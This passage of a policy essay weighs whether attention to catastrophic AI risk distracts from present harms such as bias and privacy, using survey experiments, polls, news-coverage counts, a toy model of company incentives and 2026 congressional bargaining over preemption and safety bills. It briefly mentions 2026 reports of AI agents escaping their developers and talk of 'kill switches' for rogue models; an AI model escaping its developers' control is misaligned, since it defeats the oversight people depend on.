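| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
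| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upward because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests three or four would fall below 0.05 by chance alone.

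Reading headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it. Most of their ratings of immediate harms also rose slightly, though only one of those increases was clearly more than chance. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, those ratings should have fallen.

The exception is the second study's 0.42-point drop in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It would have been respectable evidence for the critics if the third study had repeated it, but that study found a small rise. The third study is probably more reliable, because it had more participants and each rated every statement about a kind of risk instead of one picked at random. None of them were British, though, so a drop in Britain is still possible.

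People in the third study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post on the study, goes too far in saying that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

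Her caution is justified, because nobody in the experiments had to give up action on one harm to address another. A participant could rate both extinction and biased hiring 9 out of 10, but a committee chair with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. The first two studies also asked people to rank outcomes, which is closer to a real choice, but the published test of distraction uses the separate ratings. The experiments also measured the effect of five headlines, while a legislator may hear about extinction from lobbyists, donors and colleagues for years.

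Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue from message tests that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, campaigners who want public support for rules on catastrophic risk have a reason to talk about present harms as well.

### What people want from government

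Polls from 2026 suggest that most Americans want protection from both catastrophic and present harms. In a September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling center, about 8 in 10 said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About as many said the same of protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

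If 80% chose human control and 80% chose protection for workers, at least 60% chose both, because at most 40% could have left one out. So at least three quarters of those who wanted human control also wanted protection for workers, and the real proportion is probably higher.

The overlap is harder to establish for discrimination. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, which covers technology in general, reports that 83% of Americans worry about technology's effect on privacy. On discrimination, 70% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans are worried, and on the end of humanity, 46% and 37%. Democrats worry more about both, which is the opposite of what a simple trade-off between the two fears would predict. But party averages can hide how the two fears are related within individuals, so individual answers to both questions would be better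 evidence.

Concern about everyday harm also seems to have held steady through a summer of alarming news. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. When people had to choose, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents. An earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs had risen from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, a period in which California and New York enacted their catastrophic-risk laws.

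Poll wording makes it hard to tell which harm people would put first. For *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Navigator Research asked people to pick their top two concerns, and "safety and security" came first with 44%. But that option combined dangerous weapons and threats to humanity with cyberattacks and scams, so someone worried about voice-cloning scams would have chosen the same answer as someone afraid of extinction. The economy and society followed with 35% each, and a majority was concerned about every item on the list.

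Other polls put present harms higher. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) describes a Fox News survey in which 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy and 56% said it hurts job creation. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* reports that job losses and economic displacement were by far the main theme in answers to an open-ended question about the next five years.

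### News coverage

Unlike survey participants, editors have to choose what to cover, since a reporter who spends a week on rogue AI can't spend it on a biased lending program. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish debate, says that much media attention after the release of ChatGPT went to long-term risks and fears of extinction, but a count of articles gives a different impression.

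For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language news about AI from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to help identify 16,312 articles that reported negative effects of AI and sort those effects into categories. An article could count in more than one category.

| Subject | Share of articles |
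|---|---|
| Economic risks | 25.3% |
| Deception and manipulation | 18.5% |
| Privacy | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

Existential risks received 6.7% of the coverage in North America. Worldwide, privacy and discrimination each received almost twice as much coverage as existential risks, which therefore did not dominate the news.

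The model used for the count put about 15% of a checked sample into plainly wrong categories, and the articles came only from sites without paywalls. The existential category also leaves out some catastrophic risks, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, which falls under "content safety" along with hate speech and abusive images. Content safety appeared in 8.3% of articles, so even if all of those had been about weapons, the two categories together would come to less than 16%. Articles about cyberattacks would add to that share.

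A bigger problem is that these figures are totals for 34 months. They show that extinction got a small share of coverage, but not whether stories about bias became rarer when stories about extinction became more common. A monthly count from the same outlets could test that. The data also stop well before the incidents of 2026, when reports of AI agents escaping from their developers became common.

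Coverage also varies with an outlet's politics. In a companion study of six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same researchers found that right-leaning American outlets reported most often on malicious actors and misuse, and left-leaning ones on socioeconomic and environmental risks. Republican and Democratic legislators may therefore read about different dangers. Earlier research cited in *Setting the AI Agenda* suggests that politicians and the media influence each other, so it is also hard to tell which leads the other.

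### Research money

The critics' complaint about funding is plausible but poorly tested. According to Bristow and colleagues, critics also think people worried about extinction have been better organized and better at recruiting students. The funding that Swoboda and colleagues cite in reply shows AI ethics groups survived, but those groups might have grown faster without the competition.

A convincing test would track the same foundations' grants over several years. If a foundation cut its grants for research on bias by $5 million and gave the money to research on loss of control, that would be distraction. If the $5 million came instead from a new donor who had never cared about bias, bias researchers would have a smaller share of the total but no less money. Britain's decision to end its AI institute's work on bias resembles the first case, since an existing body gave up one subject to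 concentrate on others.

### Hearings in Congress

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings produced about 15 hours of testimony. Leach counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants but elsewhere mentions 21 witnesses, so industry's exact share is unclear.

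Leach agrees with the critics that the hearings sidelined present harms, but finds a different cause. Industry witnesses argued, and senators accepted, that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must build it before foreign rivals do. Nvidia's chief scientist said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Even Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, told the senators that success could be worth $14 quadrillion.

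Catastrophe came up at the hearings. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he did not expect a pause in development and compared the industry to a gold rush. Two of the six hearings had titles about present harms, one on journalism and one on election deepfakes.

This is useful evidence that optimism, like fear, can draw attention away from present harms. State legislators may have a similar bias, judging by the committee reports that Migineishvili and colleagues studied. But Leach was looking for ideas about progress and the public interest that serve the industry, and did not measure how much time each harm received. Another researcher might have listed catastrophe as a fourth theme. Testing for distraction would require timing the discussion of each harm across many committees, before and after 2023.

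### The public and the legislature

Talk of catastrophe probably doesn't distract the public from present harms. People who read about extinction risk still worry about bias and jobs, and most people who want AI kept under human control also want other protections. A small effect could still build up over years.

But legislators don't have to divide their time the way the public would. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports that AI came last among 13 issues in a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters. Navigator Research, however, found that in October 21% of Americans put AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress, up from 7% in December 2025. Even so, few members of Congress are likely to lose their seats over which AI harm they take up first, so party leaders and lobbyists have a lot of room to set the order.

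Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Representative Lori Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that Congress should "most immediately" turn the "emerging bipartisan consensus on catastrophic risk" into law. She is updating the FRONTIER Act for that purpose. She also writes that Americans "expect us to do more than merely prevent an AI-induced disaster", and mentions jobs and responsibility for AI agents that hurt people.

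Trahan puts catastrophe first at least partly because the two parties already agree on it. That is a sensible way to get a bill passed, but it can set back work on present harms even if no one is distracted from them. A privacy bill that both parties still have to negotiate has to wait, and the session may end before its turn comes. But members who have just learned how to regulate AI developers may find the next bill easier.

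The evidence does not settle whether talk of catastrophe distracts legislatures from present harms. California passed laws on both kinds of harm in 2026, which counts against a strong effect. If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act and no bill on privacy or discrimination gets a committee vote by the end of 2028, the critics' case will be stronger, but they would still have to show that employers' lobbying was not the real cause.

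## Why would a company prefer oversight limited to catastrophic risk?

The AI developers that campaign for laws on catastrophic risk may do so because they fear catastrophe. But a company that cared only about money could also prefer such laws, for reasons that vary widely in strength.

### Duties a company already performs

A law is easiest for a company to obey when it requires what the company already does. Anthropic has had a public policy on extreme risks since 2023. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published the safety framework that the law requires and described much of its content as "an evolution of practices we've followed for years". Senator Scott Wiener's office promoted the bill as a way to turn voluntary commitments into law and so create a level playing field.

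A company that already spends on safety benefits financially when its competitors have to spend too. If one developer spends $20 million a year on testing for dangerous capabilities and its competitor spends nothing, a law requiring the tests costs the first developer almost nothing extra and the second $20 million. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an interview study of industry influence, quotes a former congressional staffer who thought that large companies might want their own practices written into law so that competitors had "to be operating at that level".

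Anthropic made a less cynical version of the same argument when it endorsed SB 53, saying that without the law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. A company can want protection from careless competitors both because they are dangerous and because they have lower costs.

### Products, customers and training data

Most duties on frontier AI developers concern their internal practices. In September 2024, for example, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would have required developers of powerful models to report quarterly on their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of tests for abilities such as helping to make biological weapons. The reports did not have to cover whose personal data was in the training set or what customers did with the model, so a developer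 could have filed every report without deleting any data or losing any sales.

A disclosure rule mostly adds to a company's overhead. Privacy and discrimination rules can be much more intrusive because they can affect what the company is able to sell. A rule that required a company to remove people's data from a trained model might force it to retrain the model, and a mandatory bias test could keep a product off the market until it passed.

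This reason applies only to mild safety laws. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act could take a company's best model off the market, which would probably hurt the company more than any bias test. A company that wanted to protect its products would therefore want catastrophic-risk oversight to be limited to reports and audits, with little or no power to block a release.

Developers have not always preferred rules on catastrophic risk. In early 2024, several experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that companies were pushing governments to regulate particular uses of AI instead of general-purpose models. Rules on uses suit developers quite well because they fall largely on the bank or employer that deploys the model. A preference for light duties on themselves and heavier ones on others best fits the developers' positions in both periods.

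### Paperwork and lawsuits

The cost of complying with rules on other harms probably doesn't explain why a frontier developer would prefer oversight limited to catastrophic risk. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) estimated that its draft rules on privacy, cybersecurity and automated decisions would cost 52,326 businesses $3.5 billion in the first year. That is about $67,000 each, a trivial amount for a frontier developer.

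The official estimates of hours also don't suggest that a company would find the automated decision rules much more laborious than the frontier rule. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, an analysis of the official figures, notes that the automated decision rules were expected to take each affected business 240 to 360 hours of programmers' time. The Commerce Department estimated that its frontier reporting rule would take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Trade groups called the 5,000 hours a serious underestimate, and official estimates of paperwork are often poor.

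Liability is a better explanation. SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, while some privacy laws let the affected people sue. If such a law allowed each person $1,000 and a chatbot company mishandled the data of 3 million users, the company could owe $3 billion, or 3,000 times the maximum penalty for one SB 53 violation. Clearview AI's $50 million settlement over its face database was much smaller, but still 50 times that maximum.

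But many rules on present harms avoid this danger by leaving enforcement to officials, as Colorado's new law on automated decisions does. A developer worried about lawsuits therefore has a strong reason to oppose some of these rules but little reason to oppose the rest.

The company's costs also don't reflect the benefits to everyone else. The California Department of Finance (2024) estimated that the same draft rules would bring average benefits of $18.6 billion a year over ten years, mainly by preventing cybercrime, against average costs of about $1 billion. Even if the benefits estimate is several times too high, the rules would be worth having, but a company that bore the costs could still profit from getting rid of them.

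Companies can also reduce these costs through ordinary lobbying, without accepting a safety law in return. In May 2025, after public comments in a routine rulemaking, the California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed its rules. This cut their estimated ten-year cost from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). The agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) shows that the agency deleted its definition of artificial intelligence and removed references to deepfakes and generative models from the rules on risk assessments.

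### One rule instead of fifty

A company that operates nationwide saves money if it follows one set of rules. Anthropic has asked for a federal transparency law partly for consistency. The existing state laws on catastrophic risk are nearly identical, so a federal law on it would mainly protect the company from new requirements another state might pass, such as the frequent outside reviews that the Massachusetts Senate approved.

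State rules on privacy and hiring differ more than state rules on catastrophic risk, so a single national rule on those subjects could save companies more. But a federal law limited to catastrophic risk doesn't include one. If that law cancels state laws on hiring software, companies will have no AI-specific hiring rules to follow. That would save them even more, but the savings would come from having no rules rather than uniform ones.

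### Rivals and reputation

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs by more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. A $20 million annual safety program would use 0.2% of revenue at a developer with $10 billion in annual sales and 10% at one with $200 million. If the smaller developer left the market or raised its prices, the larger one might earn back more than it spent on the program.

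The state laws do little to keep out startups, so they don't fit the usual explanation of why big companies want AI regulation. Developers with revenue below $500 million are exempt from most of the duties. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimated that only about five to eight companies fell under SB 53, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The law can still help a careful large developer compete against a careless one.

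Support for licensing would be stronger evidence that AI companies want to shut out competitors, because a company without a license could not compete at all. In 2023 OpenAI openly called for licensing powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the think tank CSIS. By 2026, however, OpenAI was asking for federal tests that would not give the government power to approve or block a release. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors in recent decades, although such lobbying would support its argument against a central AI regulator. It adds that they have often turned existing regulation to their advantage.

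A reputation for safety may also help a company win cautious customers and recruit researchers who worry about the technology. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study gave "to look good" as a motive for companies' policy work. Another suggested that a large company may back regulation, for example on consumer privacy, when its competitors are doing something unpopular. Concern for reputation could therefore just as well lead a company to support a privacy law, so it doesn't by itself explain why a company would prefer oversight limited to catastrophic risk.

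### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle gave the best-known account of how private interests and moral causes can support the same law. In 1976 he took a government job reviewing proposed regulations and found that some companies were afraid he would get rid of expensive rules he had expected them to fight. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using the example of laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they disapproved of drinking, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they closed down the competition for a day. The Baptists gave the law a respectable public purpose, and they did not need to know that the bootleggers also supported it.

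The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has applied the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison doesn't imply that the advocates are wrong, since alcohol does a lot of damage whether or not bootleggers profit from a ban. But Yandle's bootleggers gained because the law hurt the bars, and a law covering only a handful of the largest AI developers leaves most of their smaller competitors alone. For the theory to apply here, the company would probably have to profit from another part of the bill, the clause that cancels state laws. Yandle himself called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999).

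Regulatory capture is the broader term for regulation that serves the industry instead of the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines it as any process by which special interests influence what the state does. Wei and colleagues add that the result must harm the public. Anthropic's lobbying for SB 53 would be capture under Dal Bó's definition, but under Wei and colleagues' only if the law made people worse off. The narrower definition is more useful here because nearly every law has some industry support.

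### A simple model

A rough calculation shows how these reasons combine. Take a federal bill that imposes safety duties on a company and cancels some state laws, and let

- S be the cost of the new duties to the company;
- R be what it gains in reputation or over its rivals;
- F be the cost of the state safety laws that the bill cancels;
- P be the expected cost of state rules on other harms;
- d be the share of P that the bill cancels.

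The company gains from the bill when

S < R + F + dP

Suppose that, in millions of dollars a year, S is 20, R is 5, F is 10 and P is 100. If the bill leaves all the rules on other harms in place, d is zero, and the company pays $20 million to gain $15 million. Each percentage point of d is worth another $1 million to the company, so it comes out ahead only if d exceeds 5%. A fairly small preemption clause could therefore lead a company that cared only about money to support a bill it would otherwise oppose.

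The numbers are invented, and the answer changes a lot with them.

| Case | S | R | F | P | Share of other rules the bill must cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 20 | 5 | 10 | 100 | More than 5% |
| The company already does most of what the bill requires | 4 | 5 | 10 | 100 | None |
| Rules on other harms fall mainly on its customers | 20 | 5 | 10 | 10 | More than 50% |
| The bill has strong powers to block models | 60 | 5 | 10 | 100 | More than 45% |

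P is the hardest value to guess. California's figures suggest that paperwork would add very little to P for a frontier developer, so a P of $100 million would have to come from lawsuits, limits on data or lost sales. P may be low for a developer that sells mostly to other businesses, and it is probably high for Google, which also runs advertising and consumer services.

A company must have some other reason to support a bill that cancels no other rules. State laws such as SB 53 are the obvious example. They leave other states' rules in place, so F and d are both zero and the company gains only if S is less than R. Anthropic's support for SB 53 could still be commercial, because the company was already doing most of what the law required. Its support for the Massachusetts proposal is harder to explain that way. The bill called for outsiders to review its models every 120 days, a new and substantial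 burden, and included no relief from any rule on privacy or discrimination.

The same arithmetic suggests that a safety bill is a company's second choice. Under the starting values, a moratorium that cancelled every state AI law and imposed no duties would be worth 110. A safety bill that cancelled the same laws would be worth 95, because the company would gain 5 in reputation but pay 20 for the duties. A company acting on financial interest would therefore try for the moratorium first and turn to safety legislation if that failed. OpenAI's record roughly fits this sequence, since it backed the moratorium in 2025 and campaigned for safety laws in 2026. But AI also became much more capable in between, and OpenAI gave that as its reason for reconsidering some of the California bills, so we can't tell from the timing alone which explanation is right.

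### What experts say about capture

Wei and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how AI companies seek influence. In January and February 2024, they held 17 anonymous interviews, each 40 to 60 minutes long, with experts from government, universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. They showed the experts a list of possible channels of influence and asked which ones mattered most in AI policy.

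| Channel | Interviews that named it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influencing research through money and access to computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models or releasing only flattering ones |
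| Status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' deference to executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing news coverage |

Agenda-setting is the most important way a company could displace other regulation, because a company that decides which risks officials discuss may never have to oppose rules on the others. One expert described companies holding workshops to frame which harms were "salient". Another, an AI ethics researcher, said that the attention given to generated text and images let companies avoid questions about police, military and surveillance uses. In both examples one subject crowded out another, but that subject was not catastrophic risk. The experts said companies argued against regulation by citing competition with China, economic growth and the benefits of open-source software.

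Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using policy against their competitors. One of them thought developers did not yet have this goal because they had not successfully commercialized their products, which is no longer true. Another said barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars, an argument that is much more plausible today than the first. Most did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured.

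The study is small, and the researchers excluded people then working for developers of general-purpose models. It therefore records what informed outsiders believed about companies' motives before any American state had a law on catastrophic AI risk. Its findings on companies' methods are more reliable than those on their motives, because a congressional staffer sees a lobbyist's meeting request but not the company's internal emails.

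In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Of those articles, 49 contained an argument used to justify the industry's position. The most common arguments were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it creates red tape (15), followed by appeals to the national interest. Fear of catastrophe was not among the recurring arguments, and one of the 27 mechanisms is playing down risks.

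These counts need some caution. Two people labeled each article, and before discussing their answers they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. The researchers had collected some of the articles because they dealt with capture. They sampled the 75 Reuters articles more systematically, but only from selected periods ending in March 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic began campaigning for state safety laws. So the study is good evidence about the arguments companies had been using, but much weaker evidence about 2026.

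### Executives may mean it

The simplest rival explanation is that some executives think their products could kill many people. A policy analyst told Wei and colleagues that some companies could fully support the idea that public health and safety should come first. A think tank leader they interviewed thought that sincere support existed but that more selfish actors could co-opt it.

Most big AI companies opposed SB 1047 in 2024, even though its strict duties should have protected them from competition. This also counts against the idea that big companies welcome safety laws for that protection. Obsolete points out that a licensing system might help established companies, but that "no firm wants to be exposed to more liability", and the bill would have punished careless developers through liability.

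That opposition is unsurprising under the model, though. SB 1047 had a high S and cancelled no state rules on other harms, so a company that cared only about money would have fought it. The same company could later accept safety duties in a federal bill with a broad preemption clause. The opposition to SB 1047 is good evidence against the explanation that companies want to shut out rivals, but little evidence against the explanation that they would trade safety duties for preemption.

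Companies can also make the accusation of regulatory capture in their own interest. Wei and colleagues question whether some corporate figures who make it are sincere, and cite Andreessen Horowitz, which led the opposition to SB 1047, as one example. An investor that says a safety bill favors incumbents may be right, but it also saves money if the bill fails.

A company can easily have both sincere and financial reasons to support the same bill. If its leaders would give up $10 million a year to reduce the danger, that sum belongs on the right-hand side of the inequality, and under the starting values they would support the bill even if it cancelled no rules on other harms. An outsider who sees only the support cannot tell whether the $10 million is the value leaders place on reducing the danger or the savings from a preemption clause. Even if the leaders are sincere, they depend on investors,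 who may insist on the clause.

The companies' requests about preemption reveal more about their motives than their support for safety does. A company that mainly wanted relief from other rules would ask for a high d. Anthropic has asked Congress to keep preemption narrow, which gives up most of what it could gain under the model. OpenAI in 2025 sought relief from state AI laws in general and offered only voluntary testing in return. Between the June House draft and the FRONTIER Act, the sponsors greatly narrowed the preemption but also made the safety duties much stronger, so a company that liked the first bill and disliked the second could have been objecting to either change. Members of Congress could get a clearer answer by asking each company whether it would still support the same safety duties if the bill left every state rule on privacy and discrimination in force.

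## Why do politicians and advocacy groups accept or refuse the bargain?

AI companies can ask for preemption, but only Congress can grant it, and in 2026 neither party could pass an AI law alone. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes. Republicans who wanted to override state laws therefore needed Democratic votes, and Democrats who wanted binding safety duties needed Republican support.

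Republicans had already tried to get preemption without giving anything in return. The ten-year moratorium failed in 2025 even though it was part of a budget bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. According to Trahan, the White House then tried to put the same ban into a defense bill and failed again. After that, anyone who wanted preemption had to offer something in return, and many Democrats wanted safety duties.

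### What each side would gain

Suppose two legislators score each part of a bill compared with having no federal law. The Democrat gives federal safety duties 5 points, but she subtracts 2 if the bill cancels state laws on catastrophic risk and 6 if it cancels other state AI laws. The Republican scores the duties at −3, but he adds 4 for a single national rule on catastrophic risk and 3 for cancelling the other state laws.

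| Bill | Democrat | Republican |
|---|---|---|
| Safety duties with broad preemption | 5 − 2 − 6 = −3 | −3 + 4 + 3 = +4 |
| Safety duties with preemption only on catastrophic risk | 5 − 2 = +3 | −3 + 4 = +1 |
| Safety duties as a federal floor | +5 | −3 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the choice of which laws to preempt matters so much. Only the narrow bill, which resembles the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, leaves both legislators better off than no law. The broad bill resembles the June draft.

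Greater fear of catastrophe could save the state laws on hiring and privacy or end them, depending on which legislator became more worried. If the Republican became worried enough about dangerous models to score the duties at +1, he would vote for a floor that left every state law in force. If the Democrat came to score them at 9, she would vote for the broad bill and give up the hiring and privacy laws.

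### Why catastrophic risk is the easier subject

A law on catastrophic risk draws little opposition. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, praised the bill for covering only a "handful of companies" and leaving startups alone, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A Republican can vote for such a law without angering the small businesses in his district.

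Both parties also want to be seen defending national security, and catastrophic-risk oversight fits that aim. When Trahan presented the June draft, she listed national security first among the things AI threatens. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a "kill switch" for models that go rogue, although his party is cool toward most new regulation of business.

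Discrimination rules are much harder to agree on. In June 2024 the drafters of a federal privacy bill, the American Privacy Rights Act, deleted its section on "civil rights and algorithms". IAPP's *One step forward for the American Privacy Rights Act* explains that the section would have banned the use of personal data to discriminate on the basis of protected characteristics, and required organizations to follow some basic AI governance practices. Advocacy groups had prized the section since it appeared in an earlier privacy bill. House Republican leaders still opposed the bill without it, civil rights groups wanted it back, and the committee cancelled its vote a week after the deletion. The bill had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so a discrimination rule can be dropped in Congress even when safety arguments play no part.

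But the parties don't disagree about every present harm. Office of Sen. Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* summarizes a bill by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. One aim stated in the bill's full title is to eliminate "regulatory interstate chaos", but the bill would also give AI developers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, which is much wider than preventing catastrophe. Protecting children also has support in both parties. The parties seem to divide more over discrimination, and to a lesser extent privacy, than over whether harms are present or future.

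### The Democrats before the election

Trahan's work with Obernolte split her party. On the day the two released their draft in June, a House Democratic commission on AI said it couldn't support the bill because it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that the commission had spent months consulting unions, companies and civil society groups, and that it said many of them agreed the draft was no basis for a productive discussion.

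Ted Lieu of California, one of the commission's leaders, said later that it spoke only for itself, not for the party's leadership or other House Democrats. Lieu agreed with Trahan that the issue was urgent but thought she had skipped building a consensus. The commission planned to give its own framework to the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, by the end of the year.

Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said he supported the first draft so that he and others could improve it, and that input from researchers and advocates had made the FRONTIER Act better, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The sponsors narrowed the preemption a great deal in the July text, which supports his approach. But they might not have narrowed it at all if everyone had been as accommodating as Peters, so the change also supports the critics.

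The narrower bill still didn't satisfy the leadership. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that many Democrats considered the FRONTIER Act a nonstarter because of its preemption, and that party leaders particularly resented Trahan for going over their heads. That resentment is about authority within the party and would apply whatever the bill said, so it is harder to read the Democratic opposition as a judgment on the state laws alone.

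Democrats had a tactical reason to produce alternatives that autumn. Some feared that Republicans would push through their own bill between the November election and the start of the new Congress. If the FRONTIER Act and the Senate talks were the only serious options, they would gain momentum just because they were available.

Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reports that the Senate negotiators already disagreed about how far a safety bill should go, and that Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had made her concerns public. In October she published a framework that called for "constant oversight" of frontier models by the government and independent experts but did not discuss preemption.

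Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, who both disliked the FRONTIER Act's preemption, described a plan for a federal agency to set standards and an emergency switch for shutting down models. In the same weeks, Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a jobs program, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning artificial superintelligence. Trahan herself published a bill on liability.

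### After the election

Winning both chambers in November changed what Democrats could ask for. On November 19, Beyer and Jacobs released an outline of their plan, now called the SAFE AI Act, with a Republican partner, Celeste Maloy of Utah. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties for violations, and let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

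On the same day, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act. It would place independent evaluators inside the largest developers, require reports of near misses as well as serious incidents, and let the government order specific corrections when a developer fails to control a catastrophic risk. Trahan writes that strong safety requirements once seemed the most anyone could hope for from a Republican Congress, but are now "table stakes". Four months earlier, in July, the sponsors had offered to give up state powers in exchange for such requirements.

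Democrats' plans for January 2027 go beyond catastrophic risk. Chuck Schumer, who is expected to lead the Senate, said one of his priorities was protection from higher electricity costs caused by data centers, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Trahan planned bills on independent evaluation and on companies' responsibility for harm their AI systems cause. Zoe Lofgren, who hoped to chair the House Science Committee, wanted responsible regulation that also fostered innovation.

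None of these priorities deals directly with biased hiring software or the privacy of adults. But it is hard to blame a focus on catastrophic risk for that omission, because Democrats chose a present harm that voters can see on their monthly electricity bills. An applicant rejected by software, by contrast, may never learn that software was the reason.

Passing any of this will be difficult because Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so Democrats would have to win over many Republicans. Democrats could also attach AI rules to one of the bills that must pass every year, which Trump would find awkward to reject. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thought a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition.

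Control of committees is useful even without new laws. Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath, and in October Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked five companies to report cases in which their AI tools had done things the designers did not intend. A committee could question AI companies just as forcefully about biased software or their handling of personal data. This would use some of the majority's hearing time but would need no Republican votes.

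### The Republicans' price

Republicans disagree about what they would accept. Steve Scalise, House majority leader in 2026, supported preemption of "bad local policies" but didn't specify which state laws he meant or how long preemption should last. He preferred to wait for a bill from Guthrie's committee rather than rely on Obernolte. Guthrie later endorsed part of the FRONTIER Act.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favors light regulation of technology, gave the bluntest account of what Republicans wanted in return. After Cantwell published her framework, he wrote that there would be "no compromise or effective national AI governance framework" unless she got serious about preempting state regulation of frontier models.

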